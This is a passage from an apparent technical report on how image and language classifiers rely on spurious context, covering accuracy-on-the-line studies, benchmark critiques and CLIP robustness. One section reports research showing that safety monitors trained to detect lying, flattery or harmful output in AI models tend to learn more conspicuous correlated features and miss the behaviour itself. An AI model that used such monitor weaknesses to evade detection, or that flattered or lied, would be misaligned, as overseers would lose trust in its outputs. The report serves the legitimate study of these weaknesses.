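| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is especially encouraging because it concerns accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world rather than average accuracy. But a model could still do badly on a rare combination within a region without lowering that region's score much.

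Training for longer, changing a model's settings or using a smaller random part of the training data usually moved a model along the line, not off it. This fits the finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that specialised training methods did no better than standard training. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually worsening image conditions, also supports the pattern. Larger versions of one network lost less accuracy as conditions worsened, but their higher in-distribution accuracy explained the advantage. With in-distribution accuracy controlled for, the correlation between size and out-of-distribution accuracy was −0.36.

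### Why the ranking can survive a large drop

The axes of these plots do not show plain percentages. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a trend on ordinary axes would tend to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, written $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale the step from 98% to 99% is as long as the step from 50% to about 61%. The line is then

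$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{out}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}}) + b.$$

Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1. Models that score 90%, 95% and 99% on the held-out split will then score 61%, 74% and 91% in the new place. The models rank in the same order in both and R² is 1, yet the first model loses 29 percentage points. A developer could therefore use the held-out scores to choose between the models, but would badly overestimate the accuracy of all but the best one by expecting the same scores in the new place. In the real comparisons, the line also lay below the diagonal of equal accuracy.

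Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why such lines appear. The pictures with each label form a round cloud of points, with its centre at $\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other, and a spread of $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then has a rescaled accuracy of $w \cdot \mu / (\sigma \lVert w \rVert)$, which is the distance from the boundary to the centre of the cloud, measured in units of spread. In the new place, the centre moves to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is some direction, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

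$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{out}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{w \cdot \Delta}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

If $\Delta$ is a random direction in a space of many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the weights of any classifier trained without information about it. The last term is then close to zero, so all the classifiers lie on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

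The theory also suggests why unfamiliar combinations of object and context could be an exception to the linear trend. Miller and colleagues point out that the trend can fail if an adversary who knows the models picks $\Delta$. A fleet on deployment isn't an adversary, but it changes the link between ships and waters that classifiers trained on the archive have learned to use. The last term is then negative, and most negative for the classifiers that rely most on the waters. Those may be the ones with the best held-out scores, as in the earlier example with two noisy measurements.

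### Datasets where the relation weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the relation between accuracy in and out of distribution. In Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images, the second test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44. The relation was stronger, as their theory predicts, when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures, with an R² of 0.93.

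If validation accuracy and accuracy in new contexts are inversely related, rather than just weakly related, validation is misleading and not merely uninformative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for inverse relations in Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every starting network, more passes slightly raised accuracy at the hospitals in the training data and lowered it at the new hospital.

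In-distribution accuracy varied little, so Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in sets of 24, penalizing the members of a set for relying on the same features. The accuracy of these classifiers covered a much wider range. Across them, accuracy at the familiar hospitals and at the new one rose together up to a point, beyond which higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals came with lower accuracy at the new one.

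Earlier studies could easily have missed the falling trends. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the standard classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one plot, the trends disappeared and the dots formed a vertical line. The same problem arises whenever researchers discard every model without a top held-out score. Teney and colleagues criticise the original Spawrious study on these grounds, because it reported no correlation among methods that all scored 98–99% in distribution. That range is too narrow to reveal a positive or negative correlation.

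Teney and colleagues found reversals to some degree on four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy peaked at clearly different stages of training, and the same trade-off appeared between training methods. That evidence is more relevant to ordinary practice than the Camelyon17 plots, where the clearest reversals came from classifiers trained specifically to differ from one another. But Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, designed with a strong link between bird type and background. The researchers say it is difficult to estimate how common reversals are.

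Mania and Sra offer an explanation of why reversals might be rare. Models' accuracies in the old and new places should fall along a line if each picture is about as likely in the new place as in the old one, and if a weaker model seldom gets right what a stronger one gets wrong. In the navy's archive, the hull classifier is right and the water classifier wrong on only about 1% of the photographs, so the second condition nearly holds. The first condition fails badly, because such photographs make up half of those the classifier is given on deployment.

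### A search for pictures on which better models do worse

A rise in accuracy from one classifier to the next on a whole test set can hide a fall on part of it. Suppose the navy tests three classifiers on 1,000 photographs from a new port, 800 of common combinations and 200 of rare ones.

| Classifier | In-distribution | Common combinations | Rare combinations | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 60% | 76% |
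| B | 90% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| C | 97% | 98% | 40% | 86% |

Overall accuracy in the port rises with in-distribution accuracy, but accuracy on the rare combinations falls.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this happens in widely used test sets. Their method, OODSelect, does not need to know the groups. The researchers train between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and record which test examples each one gets right. They then choose a subset $S$ of a fixed size $k$ that makes the correlation across models as low as possible:

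$$\min_{|S| = k}\; \operatorname{corr}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}}),\; \Phi^{-1}(A_{S})\Big)$$

Here $A_S$ is a model's accuracy on the subset. The correlation is 1 if the dots lie exactly on a rising line and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the program gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step until most are close to 0 or 1.

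One dataset consists of wildlife photographs from Beery and colleagues' cameras. The models trained on pictures from three locations and were tested on pictures from a fourth. Across models, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 test pictures but −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000, about 16%. For chest X-rays, the models trained on four public collections and were tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 test images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The paper's full list of results gives −0.46 for a subset of that size, with a standard error of 0.14, and −0.83 for one of 50,000.

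The list also gives rank correlations, which use only the order of the models and so are less sensitive to a few extreme ones. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset on which the ordinary correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | All examples: correlation | Selected subset | Subset: correlation | Subset: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
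| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of everyday objects (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their results. That holds for the X-rays and the comments, but the rank correlation is positive in two of the seven rows. In the wildlife subset of 1,000, the correlation was −0.77 but the rank correlation was only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18. Rank correlation matters more to someone choosing a model, because it depends on the order of the models rather than the fit of a line.

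The overall correlations for tissue images are high, whereas Miller and colleagues found no clear trend on such images. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. A collection that includes very weak models can give a correlation close to 1 even if there is no correlation among the good ones, and a developer normally chooses among the good ones.

### What the controls rule out

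A search through so many possible subsets might find a negative correlation by luck. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues split the models at random, using 60% to search for subsets, 20% to choose among the results and the last 20% to calculate the correlations they report. A subset that gave a negative correlation only because of chance mistakes by the first group of models would not give one for the last group. For the X-rays, they also searched with some families of network and tested with others, and the correlation changed in strength but stayed negative.

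Although the models are separate, the pictures are the same throughout, so the experiment does not test whether anyone could predict which new pictures will show the reversal.

Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation, so small samples are not the cause of the reversal. Another control used the examples that the most models got wrong, to check whether the search was simply finding difficult ones. Correlations on small subsets of these examples were mostly near zero. But for up to 1,000 X-rays the correlation was exactly zero, as it would be if every model got all of them wrong, and in that case the subset could not show a relation in either direction. With 7,500 X-rays the correlation was −0.44, so selecting difficult examples can also produce a negative correlation.

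Wrong labels in the test set could also produce a reversal that survives a change of models. On mislabelled X-rays, a classifier that guesses will agree with half of the labels, while one that is right about 90% of patients will agree with only about 10%. The better classifier will appear to do worse, whatever its design. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which label pictures from written descriptions, without training them on any of these datasets. The models' accuracies on the in-distribution data and on the selected subsets were positively correlated, at 0.94 for the X-rays. These correlations count against mislabelling as the explanation, because if most of the selected labels were wrong, better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. The researchers warn against reading this as proof that such models are robust, since the models may have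 trained on both sets, or neither set may match their training distribution.

Accuracy on a selected subset can have a strong negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy even if most images in the subset show no reversal. Suppose two classifiers do equally well on 45,000 of 55,000 X-rays, and the one with the better in-distribution score makes 1,000 more mistakes on the other 10,000. Its accuracy on the whole subset is then less than two percentage points lower, but many classifiers that differed in this way could give a correlation close to −1. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The correlations do not establish that, because they show a tendency across many models rather than how the best one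 ranks or how it performs on each patient.

### Whether context causes the reversals

The selected examples have things in common. In the wildlife pictures, they include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while Salaudeen and colleagues describe the excluded examples as similar to the training pictures, such as bobcats in daylight in the centre of the frame. For the X-rays, they used patients' records to compare the selected subset with the full set. The share of images with no abnormal finding was almost the same, 39% in the subset against 38% in the full set, so a change in the mix of labels does not explain the reversal. The share recorded under "Pleural Other", a category for conditions of the lining of the lungs, was 68% against 61%, and the subset also differed significantly in sex, race and the presence of medical devices.

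These differences are consistent with models relying on context, but they are too small and varied to identify a particular shortcut. A hidden animal is also harder to recognise, so models might fail on it for reasons unrelated to any link between daylight and species. To show that context caused the failures, researchers would need to change the context while keeping the object the same, as in the experiments with edited pictures. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked language models to describe what set the selected pictures apart, but the answers were inconsistent.

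Noisy training data combined with many irrelevant "nuisance" features can also make the correlation negative, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found on both synthetic and real datasets in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. More training data does not fix this and may make it worse. A negative correlation is therefore a good reason to investigate whether a classifier relies on context, but it does not prove that the classifier does. Salaudeen and colleagues softened their claim about the positive correlation. In a preprint, they described accuracy on the line as "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the abstract of the published version they say that it "can be" one.

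### Benchmarks that do not penalise the shortcut

A test set may also show accuracy on the line because it preserves the spurious correlations that the models rely on. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) called such a test set misspecified for measuring that reliance. They derived conditions under which a shift reveals the reliance, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They also audited leading datasets and found that most display accuracy on the line.

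Suppose the navy tests the water and hull classifiers at a new port where only 1.5% of ships are in unusual waters. This is an out-of-distribution test, and the scenery, cameras and ships may all be new, but the water classifier will score 98.5% and the hull classifier 98%, which confirms the wrong ranking. If 10% of the ships were in unusual waters, the water classifier would score 90% and the ranking would reverse.

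Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. Other hospitals use the tubes for the same purpose, so the model could easily score well in tests there by using the same shortcut. It would fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

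To find better tests, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change the data without an experimenter's involvement. They also advise researchers to prefer datasets without accuracy on the line. This makes sense for comparing remedies for spurious correlations, since a test can't show that a remedy removed a shortcut if using the shortcut never lowers the score. But it would be circular to discard every dataset with a rising line and then cite the rest as evidence that rising lines are rare. If the popular datasets are representative of the changes that occur when classifiers are used, their rising lines are evidence that validation usually ranks models correctly, even when those models use context. Nobody has shown that they are representative, because researchers collected them largely according to what data was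 available.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) found a similar division among methods that predict a model's accuracy in a new place, some of them from how often different models agree. The methods failed on datasets with a strong spurious correlation between label and context. Five of them ranked the models fairly accurately when applied separately to each of seven kinds of object in PACS, where there was no such correlation. Their average rank correlations with the true order were between 0.64 and 0.79. The spurious correlation probably explains the difference, although PACS differs from the other datasets in other ways too.

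*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proposes that remedies that use group labels work on datasets such as Waterbirds because the context there is simple and its link with the label changes a lot. The shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features at once. The paper also shows that the accuracy lost to a shortcut can depend on the amount of data. On digits whose colour was linked to the label, standard training with 500 examples scored 69% out of distribution, 13 points below a network trained on grey digits. With 2,000 examples it scored 90%, and the gap was 3 points. More data helped here, unlike in the noisy settings that Sanyal and colleagues studied.

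*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tested the ranking on text from several sources, each with a different mix of labels, like the hospitals with different rates of pneumonia. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy in distribution did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the mix changed. These runs differed only in their random seeds, so they are weak evidence about choosing between models, for the same reason that a vertical slice of Teney and colleagues' plot hid the trend. The size of the change in the mix predicted worst-group accuracy much better, with an R² between 0.86 and 0.97 on the three text collections.

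## Models pre-trained on very large web collections

The navy's archive has only 50 photographs of its own ships abroad, but the web probably has many photographs of warships in foreign ports. A classifier built on a model pre-trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures might recognise a hull against any coast. But the pre-trained model may itself rely on context. Even if it does not, further training on a narrow archive may bring that reliance back.

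### What CLIP gained from varied data

The best-studied model of this kind is CLIP, which labels a picture by matching it to a written description. OpenAI trained its two networks, one for pictures and one for text, on 400 million captioned pictures so that they give similar outputs for a picture and its caption.

Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set collected in much the same way as ImageNet's own, but CLIP loses only about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They measured how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds what would be expected of a model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy, so that higher ImageNet accuracy alone would not count as robustness.

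"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tests whether captions make CLIP robust. It compares two networks trained on the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs, one with their original Flickr text and the other with ordinary labels. The text made no real difference to robustness. A second experiment searched the captions of about 15 million web photographs for class names and used the matches as labels. A network trained this way, without any language model, performed about as well as one trained with CLIP's method on the same photographs. The amount of data was not the cause either, since adding data only moves a model along the line that relates accuracy on the standard test to accuracy on shifted images. The remaining explanation is the variety of the pictures, and captions help indirectly by making varied pictures easier to collect.

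*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP did well because some of its training pictures resembled the test pictures. Removing the training pictures that were closer to the test sets than ImageNet's pictures are hardly reduced accuracy. But *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that removed all the drawings, paintings and other non-photographs from the training data. CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models then largely disappeared.

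Kempf and colleagues trained their own CLIP models, on far fewer pictures than OpenAI used, to test them on combinations of object and style that were missing from the training data. For example, a model might train on photographs of cats and dogs and sketches of cats, then have to recognise sketches of dogs.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches of the tested classes |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
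| Photographs, and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Variety helped a lot, but a 16-point gap remained between models trained with and without the exact combination. Training on sketches of other classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. When they trained on sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%.

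### A watermark on cartons

Web data can also contain the same shortcut as a smaller dataset. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, usually the name of a factory or a contact person. None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set has one. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gets 76% of all validation pictures right but only 48% of the cartons. Someone reading these scores could suspect a problem with cartons but could not tell what caused it.

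Researchers tested for the shortcut by placing a transparent watermark over the centre of every validation picture. The watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, so any effect came from the presence of a watermark, not from a particular factory's name. They measured the change in accuracy on all 1,000 classes and on cartons alone.

| Model | Training data | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in carton accuracy (points) |
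|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | −3.6 | +16 |

The overall drop is hard to interpret because a watermark also hides part of the picture. For the ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 percentage points across all pictures, so the shortcut clearly caused some of its drop. For the CLIP models, it rose by at most 0.03 points, so nearly all of their drop must have another cause.

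The carton result is better evidence, because a watermark that covers part of a carton should make it harder to recognise. Photographs of cartons with watermarks also appear in LAION, the public web collection used to train two of these CLIP models, which would explain where those two learned the cue. The effect on CLIP is still small. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a rise of 12 points means six more cartons recognised.

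### Animals in unusual surroundings

Most of the test sets on which CLIP did well were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built one around CLIP's weaknesses. They collected wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and kept the animals for which a CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

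| Model | Training data | Easier background | Harder background |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% |
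| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% |

Training the ViT-B/16 on five times as much web data reduced the drop by only one point. Using a larger network or more carefully filtered data reduced it more. This fits Fang and colleagues' finding that the amount of data matters less than what is in it.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these changes of background. Their comparison has the same flaw they object to in the older test sets, but in reverse. They chose the groups because a CLIP model did badly on one of them, so we should expect models with different weaknesses to lose less accuracy. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background alone cannot explain the gaps for the models it examines. For example, a vulture in a tree may also be in a different pose from one in flight.

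Waterbirds avoids that problem because the same birds appear on both backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on it without any further training. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Since CLIP had not been trained on the unbalanced Waterbirds training set, its sensitivity to background must have come from its pre-training, although pasting the birds onto backgrounds may exaggerate the effect.

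Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, looked for rare backgrounds that caused 40 models, including several CLIP models, to make mistakes on ImageNet. A ResNet labelled a wallet in a jungle "mushroom", and another network labelled a bell against the sky "traffic light". Models of the same family mostly failed on the same pictures, with an overlap typically above 80%, so checking a prediction against several similar models would not help much.

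These examples are plausible, but the method can't show how many of the mistakes were due to background. Chegini and Feizi had ChatGPT list unusual backgrounds for each object, then had CLIP choose the closest one for each misclassified picture. CLIP could choose only from that list, so it would have assigned an unusual background even to a wallet on a table. Their remedy provides better evidence. They generated a few pictures of each object in the backgrounds where the classifier had failed, retrained only its last layer, and gained about 21% in accuracy on the difficult groups.

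### Pairs that seldom appear together

Even a very large collection can't contain every pair of objects equally often. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested how much this matters for CLIP. They counted how often pairs of words appeared in the same caption in LAION-400M and calculated each pair's pointwise mutual information:

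$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

PMI is zero if the two words appear together as often as chance would predict. Suppose "frigate" and "desert" each appear in 1% of captions. By chance, 0.01% of captions would contain both. If only 0.001% do, the PMI is about −2.3. Dividing by the separate frequencies matters because rare pairs often consist of rare words, and CLIP does worse on rare objects.

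Qu and Xie generated pictures for 200,000 pairs, each with an ImageNet object and a companion, and used CLIP to classify the object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than for the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, but this must be a correlation between averages, since CLIP is either right or wrong about any one picture. The 14-point gap is a better guide to the size of the effect. A much larger CLIP model reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

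The link between PMI and accuracy could have been an artefact of the image generator, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of companions onto real ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was up to 10 points lower when the companion rarely appeared with the object. Training CLIP further on such edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs, but hardly changed the link on the generated pictures, so the training apparently didn't fix the underlying weakness.

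CLIP's accuracy on unseen combinations of objects is at least somewhat predictable. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) studied pictures of objects that never appeared together in the pre-training data, and found that CLIP's success depended on how often each object appeared in that data. CLIP should therefore recognise a common type of ship in an unusual place more easily than a rare type.

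### Multimodal models since 2025

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether current multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words, notice objects that do not fit the scene. The test reused the pictures and correct answers from 50 yes-or-no questions in an existing benchmark, but changed the object in each question. For a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?" For a field with a cow, the new question was about a sheep that was not there. The scores are F1, which is close to accuracy on balanced questions like these, so guessing would score about 50.

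| Model | Original questions | Unexpected objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 100.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.0 | 58.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 96.0 | 58.0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96.0 | 58.0 |

A fall of about 40 points is far too large to be chance, even with only 50 questions. Li and colleagues attribute it entirely to the mismatch between object and scene, because the pictures are the same. But a vehicle beside a baseball field may also be smaller or partly hidden, which would make it harder to recognise in any scene.

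The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs, and the results are less dramatic. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6 and GPT-5 scored 78.6. GPT-5 correctly answered that 89% of the absent objects were absent, but it missed 29% of the objects that were present. It found 84% of large objects, compared with 94% on the older benchmark, so small size does not explain all of its misses. GPT-5 may have been at a disadvantage because it had helped choose the objects, by guessing from the rest of the scene which ones were unlikely. We can't infer from these results how later models would do.

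Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions, rewarding correct answers, and its score rose to 82.8. Most of the improvement was on absent objects, where accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.8%. On objects that were present but unexpected, accuracy rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%. This small gain matters for the navy because its own ships abroad are objects in unexpected places.

*DO-Bench* (2026) separates the influence of context from the strength of the visual evidence. With the picture and question fixed, stronger contextual hints in the prompt led models to answer more often that an object was absent. Cropping the picture towards the object made this answer less common at every level of hint. Cropping also enlarges the object, so the effect can't be attributed to removing the scenery alone. Still, the models could often answer correctly once the evidence was clearer. *In-Context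 Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes other work that also suggests useful visual information can be present inside a model without affecting its answer.

### Adapting a model to a narrow dataset

A navy would probably train CLIP further on its own archive before using it, because general web captions are unlikely to teach it to tell two similar frigates apart. This training can make the model worse in other contexts, as Santamaria and colleagues found with wildlife. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness, after adjusting for ordinary accuracy, fell almost steadily during such training.

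Wang and colleagues tested whether training with captions makes CLIP more robust to changes of background. They made pictures of nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds, with 80% of the pictures of each kind on a colour assigned to that kind, and trained CLIP further on them. When they changed the colours, CLIP was no more robust after training with captions than after ordinary training with labels. Captions that named the background colour as well as the object did not help either.

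*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses a harsher test. Its adaptation data contain pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and show each animal in only one background, with no counterexamples. The test includes images of each animal in the other's background. The animal and the background predict the label equally well in the adaptation data, so the result depends on which of them the pre-trained model makes easier to use.

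One remedy is to limit how much adaptation can change the classifier. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier in the standard way on 80% of the training data and uses the other 20% to correct it. Each example $i$ in that 20% gets a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$, where $p_i$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $p_i = 0.05$ gets about 37 times the weight of one with $p_i = 0.95$.

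The method then finds the few directions in which the features of these heavily weighted examples vary most. If $z$ is the list of features for a picture and the columns of $V_k$ are the top $k$ directions, the corrected scores are

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top z.$$

Only the small matrix $A$ is learned. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so with two labels an ordinary last layer has 4,096 weights. With $k = 10$, the correction has only 20, which leaves it little capacity to learn new coincidental patterns in the data.

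The method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 90.1% without using any group labels, even to choose settings. Changing the whole last layer with the same weights gave 82.0%, and the result varied much more between runs. On CelebA the method raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 82.8%, but on MultiNLI only from 66.4% to 69.7%.

These results are good, but they give little direct evidence about web-scale models because the image networks were ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that the correction can't supply features the network never learned, and that the adaptation data must include examples of the failures. The correction could amplify the effect of the navy's 50 photographs of its own ships abroad but, like JTT, it couldn't help if there were no such photographs.

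### Classifiers that look for flattery and lies

Developers also adapt language models to recognise unwanted behaviour in other models, such as flattery, lying or harmful advice. The examples they collect can have the same gaps as a picture archive. Suppose the user was seeking approval in every example of flattery and in none of the honest examples. A classifier could learn to detect users who want approval instead of flattery. It would score well on held-out conversations from the same collection but miss the rare cases in which a model flatters a user who isn't seeking approval.

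Researchers measured which of two properties a classifier learns when the two always occur together in training. They chose 37 properties of text, including language, tone, lying and flattery, and combined them in 663 pairs. For one pair, the training texts were Spanish code and English prose, so each language always came with the same type of text. When they then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

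They repeated this for every pair, and with the match reversed, in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they adjusted the whole language model, Qwen3-1.7B. With a probe, they left the model unchanged and fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal activations, much as in last-layer retraining. They found that each property could be given a single number, its strength $s$, such that

$$\text{preference for } A \text{ over } B \approx s_A - s_B.$$

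The preference is the log-odds that the classifier follows property $A$, averaged over the two test groups. Each property has a strength, similar to a chess rating, and the difference between two properties' strengths predicts which one the classifier prefers. Strengths estimated from the other pairs correctly predicted the preferred property in a new pair 92% of the time for fine-tuning and 97% for probes.

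Language and odd spelling, such as numbers in place of letters, were among the strongest properties, while lying, harmfulness and flattery were among the weakest. In one example, the researchers gave a classifier a flat-toned passage in which every sentence was false. It classified the passage by its tone rather than its truth, with odds of about 270 to 1. The researchers therefore worry about safety monitoring, because when an unwanted behaviour always comes with something more conspicuous, a classifier will tend to learn the conspicuous thing and miss the behaviour when it appears without it.

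Naming the property to judge in the prompt usually helped fine-tuning but had almost no effect on probes. When fine-tuned, a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, learned the safety-related properties more readily, especially harmfulness, but it still learned most of them only weakly. Counterexamples also helped, and their number mattered rather than their share of the data. The theory of geometric skew would roughly predict this, because adding copies of common examples does not change the classifier the theory describes.

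The researchers also added one of the two missing groups to the training data, labelled by the weaker property. The classifier then classified the remaining group correctly in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the other property was much stronger, and most of the failures involved safety-related behaviour such as lying. Three groups out of four can therefore be enough for a language model to classify the fourth correctly, as in Mahajan and colleagues' theory, but this is less reliable for safety-related behaviour, which matters most here.

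These results are preliminary. Language models wrote the passages, and an AI system ran most of the experiments. The researchers think their overall account is about 80% likely to be right, and that at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong. The pairs used in training were also perfectly matched, and real collections of flattery or lies may not be. A few genuine counterexamples could make a large difference if someone knew to look for them.

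## Tests that can expose the failure before deployment

The tests a navy can run on its classifier depend on what it knows about its photographs. Some require a record of where each photograph comes from. Others require only a suspicion that the waters in the photographs affect the classifier's predictions, and a few require neither.

### Holding out whole places

A random held-out split contains the same ports and cameras as the training data. The navy can instead hold out every image from one port, camera or year, if the archive records that information. In leave-source-out cross-validation, researchers hold out each source in turn and average the scores.

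Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared random splits with leaving out whole sources, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. Random splits consistently overestimated how well a classifier would do at a new source, even when the training data came from several sources. Leaving out whole sources gave estimates with almost no bias, but they varied more. This is to be expected because five sources give only five examples of a change of source, however many patients each has.

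Random splits can also put near-copies in both the training and held-out data. In one source, Leinonen and colleagues found 132 recordings that duplicated others exactly. A ship archive probably has many more near-copies, since photographers take several pictures of a ship in a row. The navy should at least keep all photos from the same port visit on one side of the split.

Holding out one port may not be enough. If the navy holds out a home port, nearly all the test photographs will show own ships, and a classifier that recognises home waters in general will pass. A better test holds out a combination of ship and location, by keeping all 50 photographs of own ships abroad out of training. This test is harder than the real task, because the final classifier could train on some of those photographs.

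Neither split reveals a shortcut that works in every source. For example, chest tubes would help a classifier detect collapsed lungs at a held-out hospital too.

### How many photographs each group needs

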